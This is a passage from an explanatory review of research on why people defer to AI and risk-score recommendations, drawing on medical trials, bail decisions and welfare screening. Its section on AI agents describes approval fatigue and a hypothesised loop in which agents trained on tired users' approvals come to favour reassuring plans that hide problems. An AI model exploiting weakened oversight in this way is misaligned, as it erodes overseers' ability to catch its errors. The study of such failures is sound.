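These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation harms the judgment of someone who reads it. Half of the advice in the flawed set was sound, and *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT. But here too, the trial compared flawed advice with good advice and had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians given the flawed set did worse than they would have with no chatbot.

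Doctors don't always take a chatbot's advice, even when it would help them. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and the others scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial didn't measure why the doctors gained so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

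### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In the experiments so far, people judged one case at a time. Reviewers might do better when they can see the outcomes of many decisions and learn that the system is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient, then immediately learned whether that patient had recovered. The labels actually had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70 percent recovered with or without treatment, so the treatment was useless.

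At the end, the physicians rated from 0 to 100 how well the treatment worked for each group. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Patients treated | Rated effectiveness | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First experiment, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second experiment, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
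| Second experiment, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, following the labels led each physician to treat about ten fewer "low sensitivity" patients than "high sensitivity" ones, which at those recovery rates means about five fewer recoveries.

The physicians may have failed to learn partly because following the advice kept them from seeing the evidence against it. In the first experiment they treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, so they saw only about three untreated, which gave them very little basis for judging what the treatment added. They left about 13 of the "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and their average rating for that group was almost exactly right. A welfare office that stops payment on every high score has the same problem, because it never finds out how many of those claims were honest.

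This can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment physicians left most of the "low sensitivity" patients untreated and still thought the treatment worked. People often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway, whether or not an AI is involved. Only the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients is associated with the label.

Vinas and colleagues didn't test a group that received no classification or one that received it from a human expert, so the experiments don't show how much the word "AI" mattered. In their earlier study, members of the public made the same mistake when given a classification. The physicians may also have had sensible reasons to defer. They knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them that the system was experimental, and doctors learn to follow established protocols. Vinas and colleagues accept that this is possible,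 but point out that the physicians also rated the treatment incorrectly. Following a protocol doesn't prevent someone from noticing that patients in both groups recover equally often.

### Puzzles and chatbots

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave report three experiments in which 1,372 people with no special training attempted reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

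People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of a group without the chatbot when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made participants more confident, even though many of its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, in which people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning. It is close to deference as defined above, except that a person can defer after careful thought. The puzzles are fairly hard, and people often get them wrong without help. But checking a suggested answer takes only simple arithmetic, unlike a radiologist's second look at a blurred image.

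### What experience protects against

Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. In the pathology study, reliance on the AI, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. The effect is modest, and only two of the 28 participants had worked for less than five years.

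*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which fluent explanations of wrong AI answers reduced accuracy by about 21 percent among non-physicians. Physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students, who had much of the knowledge but little practice, deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had worked for more than ten years on average and still followed a meaningless label. Their experience may not have protected them because the disease was invented, so they had no past cases to draw on. An experienced radiologist, by contrast, can compare a suggestion with thousands of earlier images. If that is right, twenty years of reading payslips would help a caseworker question a score based on wages, but would help little with one based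 on patterns of phone use.

Skilled people also have more accuracy to lose when they use an automated tool. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) cites a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used one. A less skilled reader would have missed many of those cancers even without the tool.

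Experts may also be unreliable when reporting their own deference. Requarth describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices. The prices influenced both groups' valuations equally. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement. The experiment didn't involve AI, but its result is a reason not to measure deference by asking reviewers whether they think for themselves.

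Knowing about AI is a different kind of expertise, and there is little evidence that it helps. All the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken the course, and it didn't fully prevent them from accepting wrong recommendations. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. In another study that Requarth cites, people used ChatGPT to answer questions from the American law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance and less accurate in judging it.

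### Planted errors and rare ones

None of these percentages applies directly to a workplace, because experimenters make errors common enough to count. The suggestions in the mammography experiment were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, and the flawed set in the Pakistani trial was wrong in three of six. Sánchez notes that the mammography experiment's error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

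This distorts the results, but it isn't clear in which direction. Rare errors are easier to miss, as the experiments with rare targets in images suggested, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that more accurate automation is known to increase automation bias. Both effects would make deference worse at work than in the laboratory. But participants in an experiment know that no patient will suffer, and they usually can't order another test or ask a colleague, which could make deference worse in the laboratory. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones a real system makes. The pathology study avoided this problem by using a working model.

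Total harm depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as how often people accept its errors. Suppose one AI is wrong in 30 of 100 cases and its reviewers accept 60 percent of those errors. Accepted errors then lead to 18 wrong decisions. If a better AI is wrong in one case out of 100 and its reviewers accept 90 percent of its errors, accepted errors lead to fewer than one wrong decision per 100 cases. The second group of reviewers defers more, but far fewer people are harmed, although a person who receives a wrong recommendation is less likely to have it caught.

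In MASAI, a Swedish trial conducted in real screening, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, some of which a reader may have missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it). The researchers didn't count how often radiologists accepted the AI's mistakes. Radiologists may have done so often, but not often enough to cancel out the benefit of the cancers the AI helped them find.

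## Why do people defer, and does it grow with use?

People accept wrong recommendations for different reasons, which call for different responses from an office. A caseworker who trusts a fraud score too much may need to see more of its mistakes. That is unlikely to help a caseworker who already recognizes a mistake but fears being blamed for overriding the score.

### Trust and attention

It is reasonable to rely more on a system that has usually been right, but a caseworker may see too few errors to judge how often they occur. A system that gets 5 percent of claims wrong still has a 36 percent chance of getting twenty in a row right, and the caseworker hears about an error only if someone discovers it. A good record on ordinary claims is also weak evidence that the system will get an unusual one right, such as a claim with double-counted wages.

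Evidence is mixed on whether a system's early success makes people defer to it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, cite earlier research in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. Their own experiment found no such effect. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures but presented them as an AI's work. Half the participants saw three correct figures first, and the rest saw three wrong ones. Over the next seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure, the two groups accepted errors about equally often. Three tables may be too few to change anyone's mind, or people may have arrived with firm views about AI.

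Trust can't fully explain deference. The students in Skitka's simulated cockpit underestimated the aid's reliability, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

Attention can also fall when there is rarely anything to find, as Bainbridge observed of control rooms. This can happen even to someone who doubts the system. An AI can narrow where people look, too. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used software that marks possible growths in the bowel. That may be efficient when the software marks every growth, but it makes an unmarked one easier to miss.

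### The effort of objecting

Rejecting an AI's recommendation usually takes more work than accepting it. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra work by making half of their participants type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. The others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. But they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68 percent against 66 percent for the others. That difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis.

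In signal detection terms, the typing seems to have raised people's threshold for objecting without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. A welfare office could cause the same shift by requiring staff to write a justification for overriding a recommendation but only click to approve one. The office's accuracy might not change, but if the system recommends stopping payments, more families would wrongly lose support and fewer dishonest claimants would keep it.

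People may also decide that checking isn't worth their time. Suppose a caseworker takes ten minutes to check a claim and catches half of the system's errors. If the system is wrong on one claim in twenty, the caseworker spends nearly seven hours checking for each error caught. If the system improves until it is wrong on one claim in a hundred, that rises to more than thirty-three hours. The caseworker then has less reason to check, although each uncaught error does as much harm to the person affected as before.

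*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a design that offers people evidence on both sides of a decision instead of a recommendation. Only 62.6 percent of participants looked at both sides every time, even though the task paid substantial bonuses. The study suggests that the others may have weighed the benefit of looking at both against the time it took, though they may also have distrusted a system whose performance they had only read about.

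### First answers and deadlines

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer you see. A caseworker who thinks the fraud score is unreliable might still start from 87 and adjust down to 70, when they would have estimated 20 from the payslips alone.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the right grade, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. A teacher who accepted the 5 would be three points off. On average, the teachers' grades were off by about 1.5 points when the right grade was 8, and by almost 2 points when it was 2.

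Grades were this far off whether the teachers believed the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI, so people can anchor on a suggestion without any special faith in machines. But every group in the experiment saw a suggestion, so it can't show how much of the error the 5 caused.

Evidence conflicts on whether time pressure increases deference. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people anchored more on an AI's answer when they had less time. But in the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, a countdown made experts' estimates less accurate without making them abandon correct estimates more often. Rushing may also worsen people's own judgement, so only some of a hurried caseworker's extra mistakes would come from deference.

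Taking longer does not reliably help either. In their experiment, Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between total time and accuracy. With adjustment for other differences, slower participants were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong figures, but they also rejected more correct ones. Participants chose their own pace, so careful people may simply have worked more slowly.

### Bonuses and blame

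Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus of 75 pence, on top of their £1.95 pay, for ranking in the top tenth for accuracy. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small or too hard to win, but there were also some errors that extra effort could not fix. Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as mixed-up digits, but only 31 percent of those that required them to understand the reporting rules.

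Fear of blame is a different reason to defer, because it can lead people to accept a recommendation they believe is wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Brown radiology researcher Michael Bernstein and colleagues. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Some jurors heard nothing about AI. Others learned that an AI had either found the bleed or missed it too, and some of these jurors also learned how often the AI was wrong.

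| What jurors heard about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and jurors knew how often its all-clears were wrong | about 33% |
| It found the bleed | 73% |
| It found the bleed, and jurors knew that half of its alarms were false | 49% |

The last figure deserves some caution because it comes from AZmed, which sells AI for radiology. But *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) also reports that fewer jurors ruled against the doctor when they knew the AI's error rate. In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 78.7 percent of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. Bernstein suggested to AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, that people have "magical thinking about AI" and overestimate its accuracy.

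These results give a radiologist a reason to go along with an AI while privately disagreeing. Suppose the AI flags 1,000 scans, and the radiologist sees only a 2 percent chance of a bleed on each. Clearing them all would mean missing 20 bleeds. If all 20 patients sued, and won as often as the mock jurors sided with them, the radiologist would lose about 15 cases, compared with 11 without the AI. Ordering another test each time would avoid most of that risk at someone else's expense, even though the radiologist would still think 98 percent of the flags were false. Bernstein calls the result "defensive medicine", which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

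A researcher who only counts accepted recommendations can't tell a radiologist who spots the AI's errors but accepts its recommendations anyway from one who is convinced by them. Training in spotting errors wouldn't help the first radiologist, who has already spotted them.

People are mostly under pressure to accept the AI's alarms. A radiologist who suspects a bleed on a scan that the AI marked as clear gains little protection by staying quiet, since half of the jurors sided with the patient even when the AI had also missed the bleed. A caseworker would face similar pressure if managers investigated every fraud that a high score had predicted but never checked whether honest claimants had lost their payments.

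How the radiologist reached the decision also matters to jurors. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which the AI correctly flagged a bleed and the radiologist overruled it. Jurors were less likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan first without the AI and then with it than if the radiologist had read it only once, with the AI's output in view.

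The mock jurors read short case summaries instead of watching a trial, and the experiments didn't measure how radiologists respond to the legal risk. Bettelheim notes that there are few real legal precedents. Doctors may still be influenced by what they expect a jury to do. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

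### People who discount the advice

People also ignore advice that would have helped them. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but patient information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew, which is the double counting that Amin and colleagues modelled. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which people lost trust in an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even though it did better than humans.

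The same habit can lead someone to discount good advice and defer to bad advice. Suppose a caseworker always averages their own estimate with the system's. On one claim, the caseworker sees a 30 percent chance of fraud and the system's estimate is 80 percent. If the system has better evidence and the best estimate is 70, the caseworker's 55 gives the system too little weight. On another claim, the two estimates are the same, but the system double-counted wages and the right answer is 30. The caseworker again settles on 55, which is 25 points too high. Giving the system more weight on every claim would fix the first mistake and worsen the second.

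The label "AI" can itself increase deference, but the effect is neither large nor general. In the grading experiment, when the student deserved an 8 and the suggested grade was 5, teachers who thought the suggestion came from an AI gave grades about 0.3 points further from the right one than teachers who thought it came from a colleague. This made their error 22 percent larger. When the student deserved a 2, the label made no significant difference. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore broader than the result.

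Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw harshness as a sign that the AI was competent, but their own data cast doubt on this. On average, teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's even when the grade was harsh, and they gave those ratings only after grading.

People can also obey an AI without thinking it is right about anything. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) showed 977 Americans twenty coins worth ten cents each. One coin disappeared every second, and participants could stop this at any time and keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a sign changed, which cost them $1.20. Breaking it carried no penalty and harmed nobody. Still, 64.3 percent followed the rule when ChatGPT had chosen it, compared with 63.9 percent when another participant in online studies had chosen it.

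The researchers had expected people to obey the human more. Participants felt less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow participant, but this made no difference to how many complied. The result suggests that if managers present accepting a fraud score as the rule, some caseworkers may comply whatever they think of AI. It doesn't show that they would, because the coin task involved no advice about facts and very little money.

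In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, attitudes towards AI predicted deference better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The researchers had surveyed 1,230 of the participants a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, while sceptics objected more often, including to correct figures. More than half of the figures that counted towards the results were wrong, which gave people who objected readily an advantage. With a system that is right 95 percent of the time, the same readiness could make decisions less accurate, so these results don't show that an office should hire sceptics.

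Age and education also matter, though the evidence is weaker. Participants over 34 accepted fewer wrong figures than younger ones. In the grading experiment, the extra deference to a harsh AI was clear among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It was small and uncertain among teachers who were older, had only a first degree, taught science or felt less confident with technology. Some of these differences could be due to chance. Years of teaching made no significant difference, perhaps because the checklist left little for experience to add.

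### What long use does to skill

These experiments were too short to show whether deference grows over months of use. Deskilling could make it grow. A caseworker who rarely assesses claims unaided gets worse at spotting the system's errors, and so has more reason to defer.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel that looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez reviews, used records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval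 1.6 to 10.5).

The drop remained after statistical adjustment, but the researchers had not assigned doctors or patients at random. Sánchez notes that the season, other changes over time or a different mix of patients could explain the drop. For example, if doctors tended to use the AI on patients more likely to have adenomas, they would find fewer in the patients examined without it, however carefully they looked. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unaided detection.

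Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) measuring 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
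| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Three of the experienced doctors found polyps less often than at the start and three found them more often.

The Norwegian results don't rule out deskilling. The less experienced doctors' examinations in the last phase came an average of about 17 months after those in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, which may mean they never relied on it much. Without adjustment for differences between patients, the 95 percent confidence interval for their odds of finding a polyp ran from 24 percent lower than before to 12 percent higher, so a modest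 decline is possible.

The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore be temporary. The Polish doctors may, for example, have got used to waiting for a prompt without losing the ability to find adenomas. But even if the habit fades after people stop using AI, it would still weaken a reviewer who uses it every day.

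### Approving an agent's actions

The problem may be worse for people who supervise *AI agents*, systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running code. Many agents ask the user's permission before certain actions. If an agent asks 150 times in a day and each request takes two minutes to assess properly, the user spends five hours on approvals. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the result as *approval fatigue*, in which users keep approving requests but stop paying close attention to them.

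A user overseeing an agent wants the task finished but also has to judge whether each step is safe. That means keeping track of the agent's plan, what it has already done and what could go wrong next, often while it produces text faster than the user can read. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers coped by taking shortcuts. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests.

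Mitchell and colleagues don't report how often users approve requests or how this changes over time. A rising approval rate alone wouldn't prove fatigue, because the agent may have improved or the user may have learned which requests are harmless. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for other signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviews that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex.

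The larger claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". This extends Bainbridge's ironies of automation to AI agents: users lose practice and concentration but still have to handle the rare cases that go wrong. Someone who has always worked with an agent may never have learned the task.

Much of the evidence for this claim concerns people who hand their own work to an AI, not people whose job is to review an AI's output. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on skill loss, programmers' accounts of their boredom, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. This evidence makes the claim plausible, but the Norwegian trial found no lasting loss, and a reviewer who regularly investigates cases in depth might keep skills that someone who only clicks "approve" would lose.

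One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that search engine users evaluate results, while agent users must authorise actions, which requires following a plan as it unfolds. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. These arguments suggest that adapting would be hard, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt.

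Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and activity logs would help, but they don't accept the objection that these would solve the problem. They point out that users rarely study explanations in detail, and that an explanation can be wrong or can itself anchor the user's judgment. A better display also wouldn't make a tired user less tired.

Approvals from tired users could also affect the agents. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, and may treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well. If users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training could favour short, reassuring plans over plans that make problems easy to see. Users would then find errors even harder to notice, and their approvals would become an even worse guide for training. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't document a case of it.

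## What happened when courts and public agencies relied on human review?

American courts have used risk scores long enough for researchers to study how judges respond to them in thousands of real cases. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and whether they must first pay *cash bail*, a deposit meant to give them a reason to return to court. Many courts give the judge a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again.

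Most of these tools are simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, note that the tools mainly use traditional statistics and a few facts, such as age and criminal record. In a review they cite, six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of accuracy. At that level, a tool would score a defendant who later got into trouble above one who didn't roughly two times in three, which leaves judges with many errors to correct.

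### Bail by phone in Kentucky

In Kentucky, a court officer interviewed each defendant, filled in a checklist and added up the points to get a score. Within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail, the same officer described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. From June 2011, a state law recommended release without cash bail for anyone with a low or moderate score. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

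Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* found that the law substantially changed bail decisions but only slightly increased the number of people released, partly because some defendants would have paid bail and gone home anyway. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests also rose.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score. Officers could already tell judges a defendant's risk level before June 2011, when the law added a recommendation based on that level. Decisions not to require cash bail then rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. If judges had used the tool only for information, the recommendation should have had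 no effect, because it was based on a risk level they could already be told.

The law also required discussion of the risk level, which judges had previously considered in only about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cut-off. It also increased them by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, even though any judge could see that these people were low-risk.

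Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could say that the law had recommended release. The radiologists in the mock-jury experiments had a similar incentive to order more tests. The results fit this explanation, but judges may also have been doing what the legislature wanted. That kind of deference isn't clearly a failure, since the legislature had passed the law to reduce the number of people in jail.

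Kentucky's experience suggests that deference doesn't always grow with use. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) also examined Virginia, where judges received risk scores at sentencing. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac later found that the recommendations became less influential there over time.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Kentucky changed its law for everyone at once, which makes it hard to tell whether the advice improved decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received advice from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen half of 1,891 cases, and the researchers calculated what the tool would have recommended in the other half. The judge held a hearing in every case and was free to ignore the advice.

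| | Judge without the advice | Judge with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the tool's recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| No cash bail, although the tool recommended it | 57% | 48% |
| Cash bail, although the tool recommended none | 15% | 11% |

The percentages in the last two rows are shares of the cases in which the tool made that recommendation. The advice influenced the judge somewhat, but the judge still rejected about half of the cash bail recommendations.

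It is difficult to tell whether these decisions were right. If the judge releases someone without bail, the court later learns whether they stayed out of trouble. If the judge sets bail, nobody learns what would have happened without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues solve part of this problem through randomisation. Everyone who would have stayed out of trouble if released without bail belongs to one of two groups:

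share who would have stayed out of trouble = released without bail and stayed out of trouble + needlessly given cash bail

Because the researchers assigned cases at random, the share on the left should be the same with and without the advice. The court can observe the first group on the right. If that group were three percentage points larger with the advice, the share of cases with needless bail must be three points smaller. The researchers can therefore measure the change in needless bail without knowing how common it is.

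The study found no significant change in how often the judge set bail needlessly, in how often releases went wrong, or in the total of the two. The advice also did not make the judge better at choosing which recommendations to override.

The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, because it would have led to more needless bail. No defendant's bail depended on the tool alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for its errors, but even the lowest rate of needless bail in that range was higher than the judge's. Whether the judge is clearly better overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the aim is to prevent missed court dates, the judge is clearly better when needless bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a release that goes wrong. If the aim is to prevent violent crime, the threshold is 0.35 times. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio from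 0.01 to 100.

The judge was therefore a useful check on the tool but made no better decisions with its help. In the synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, people and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with. The Dane County analysis used interim data from about 40 percent of the trial's cases, so the full results could differ. Llama 3, an open language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts, but newer models might do better.

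### Decisions on paper in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial of the same tool in Utah, where judges had less information. They decided online, without seeing the defendant or hearing from any lawyer. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal history they chose to look up. In a random selection of the 9,855 cases, they also had the tool's advice.

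These judges were much harsher than the tool. They set cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7 percent of all cases without the advice, and in 46.1 percent with it. The share of defendants released without cash bail rose from 18.3 to 23.6 percent. In Dane County, the tool had been harsher than the judge. Each place converts the scores into recommendations differently, but the contrast suggests that a tool's effect depends on what the reviewer would have done without it.

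Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score estimates whether someone will be arrested again if released, not whether bail would prevent it. They divide defendants into four types: those who wouldn't reoffend with or without bail, those whom bail would keep from reoffending, those who would reoffend regardless, and those who would reoffend only because of bail, for example after losing a job while in jail. A high score can't distinguish the second type from the third, but bail protects the public only from the second.

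Whether the Utah judges did better with the advice depends on how much harm is assigned to each result. Assigning more harm to cash bail itself widens the range of other assumptions under which the judges did better with the advice. Under some assumptions, the data weren't sufficient to tell whether they did better.

### Why judges override

Some judges improve a lot on an algorithm's score, but most seem not to. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* describes research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in an American city where judges saw both scores and recommendations. A small fraction of the judges did better than the algorithm, and most did worse.

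The difference seems to lie in how the judges used information that the algorithm lacked. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. The study included only 62 judges, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it helps explain why access to extra evidence is not enough, because reviewers can give weight to the wrong parts of it.

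Judges may also respond to pressures unrelated to the defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal afterward. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The judges may have been trying to avoid a news story that could lose them the election.

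A judge can also decide first and use the score afterwards. In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large American courts described citing scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. Such decisions match the score but aren't deference, since the score may have changed only the stated reason.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges, and that existing evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. This is important evidence to set against the laboratory results, though it mostly concerns simple tools in American criminal courts. Judges also have high status, legal independence and a long tradition of deciding for themselves, all of which a junior official with a daily quota lacks.

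### Child abuse calls in Allegheny County

The best evidence that officials can catch a system's errors comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's call screeners decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each case from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of ending up in care reached 18, the tool marked the investigation as "mandatory", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

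For some time, the tool wrongly read parts of families' records as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared how screeners treated families with correct and incorrect scores. They used 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced. The accidental errors let them study this in real cases, where planting errors would have been unethical.

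The screeners did use the tool. They investigated 58 percent of the cases that would have warranted a mandatory flag before they had it, and 71 percent afterwards. The share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45 percent, probably because the county was already investigating as many cases as it had the resources for.

The screeners also noticed many scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. Families who should have had a mandatory flag were about as likely to be investigated whatever score appeared on the screen, even if it was more than 12 points too low. The screeners avoided most of the omission errors that the fault could have caused.

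Screeners were less good at rejecting false alarms. They chose not to investigate 43 percent of the cases that were wrongly given a mandatory flag, compared with 34 percent of all cases with one. The difference suggests some limited ability to recognize wrong flags. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear pattern when a score below the top range was higher than it should have been.

A "correct" score here is the one the tool would have calculated from the right records, and it may not reflect what was happening in the home. A screener might have had good reason to investigate a wrongly flagged family. But the investigators' later decisions suggest that the screeners had noticed something real. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was underestimated later received services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

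De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the work helped. The screeners had heard the call, which was not part of the tool's input. They could look up the family's records in a separate system, where the missing history was still recorded correctly. They had also learned to assess cases before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had both the epistemic access and the causal power to correct an error.

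The researchers couldn't test these explanations separately. The last one is a reason for caution about the future, because screeners hired after 2016 may never have practised without a score. The tool didn't explain its scores. An explanation that listed the wrong zeros might have exposed the fault, or persuaded screeners that they didn't need to check the records.

### Police risk scores in Spain

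Spanish police changed their system's scores far less often. When a woman reports violence by a current or former partner, an officer answers a standard list of questions about the case in software called VioGén. The software assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection she gets. The Eticas Foundation (2022), an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* that officers, who could raise the level but not lower it, kept the automatic level in 95 percent of cases.

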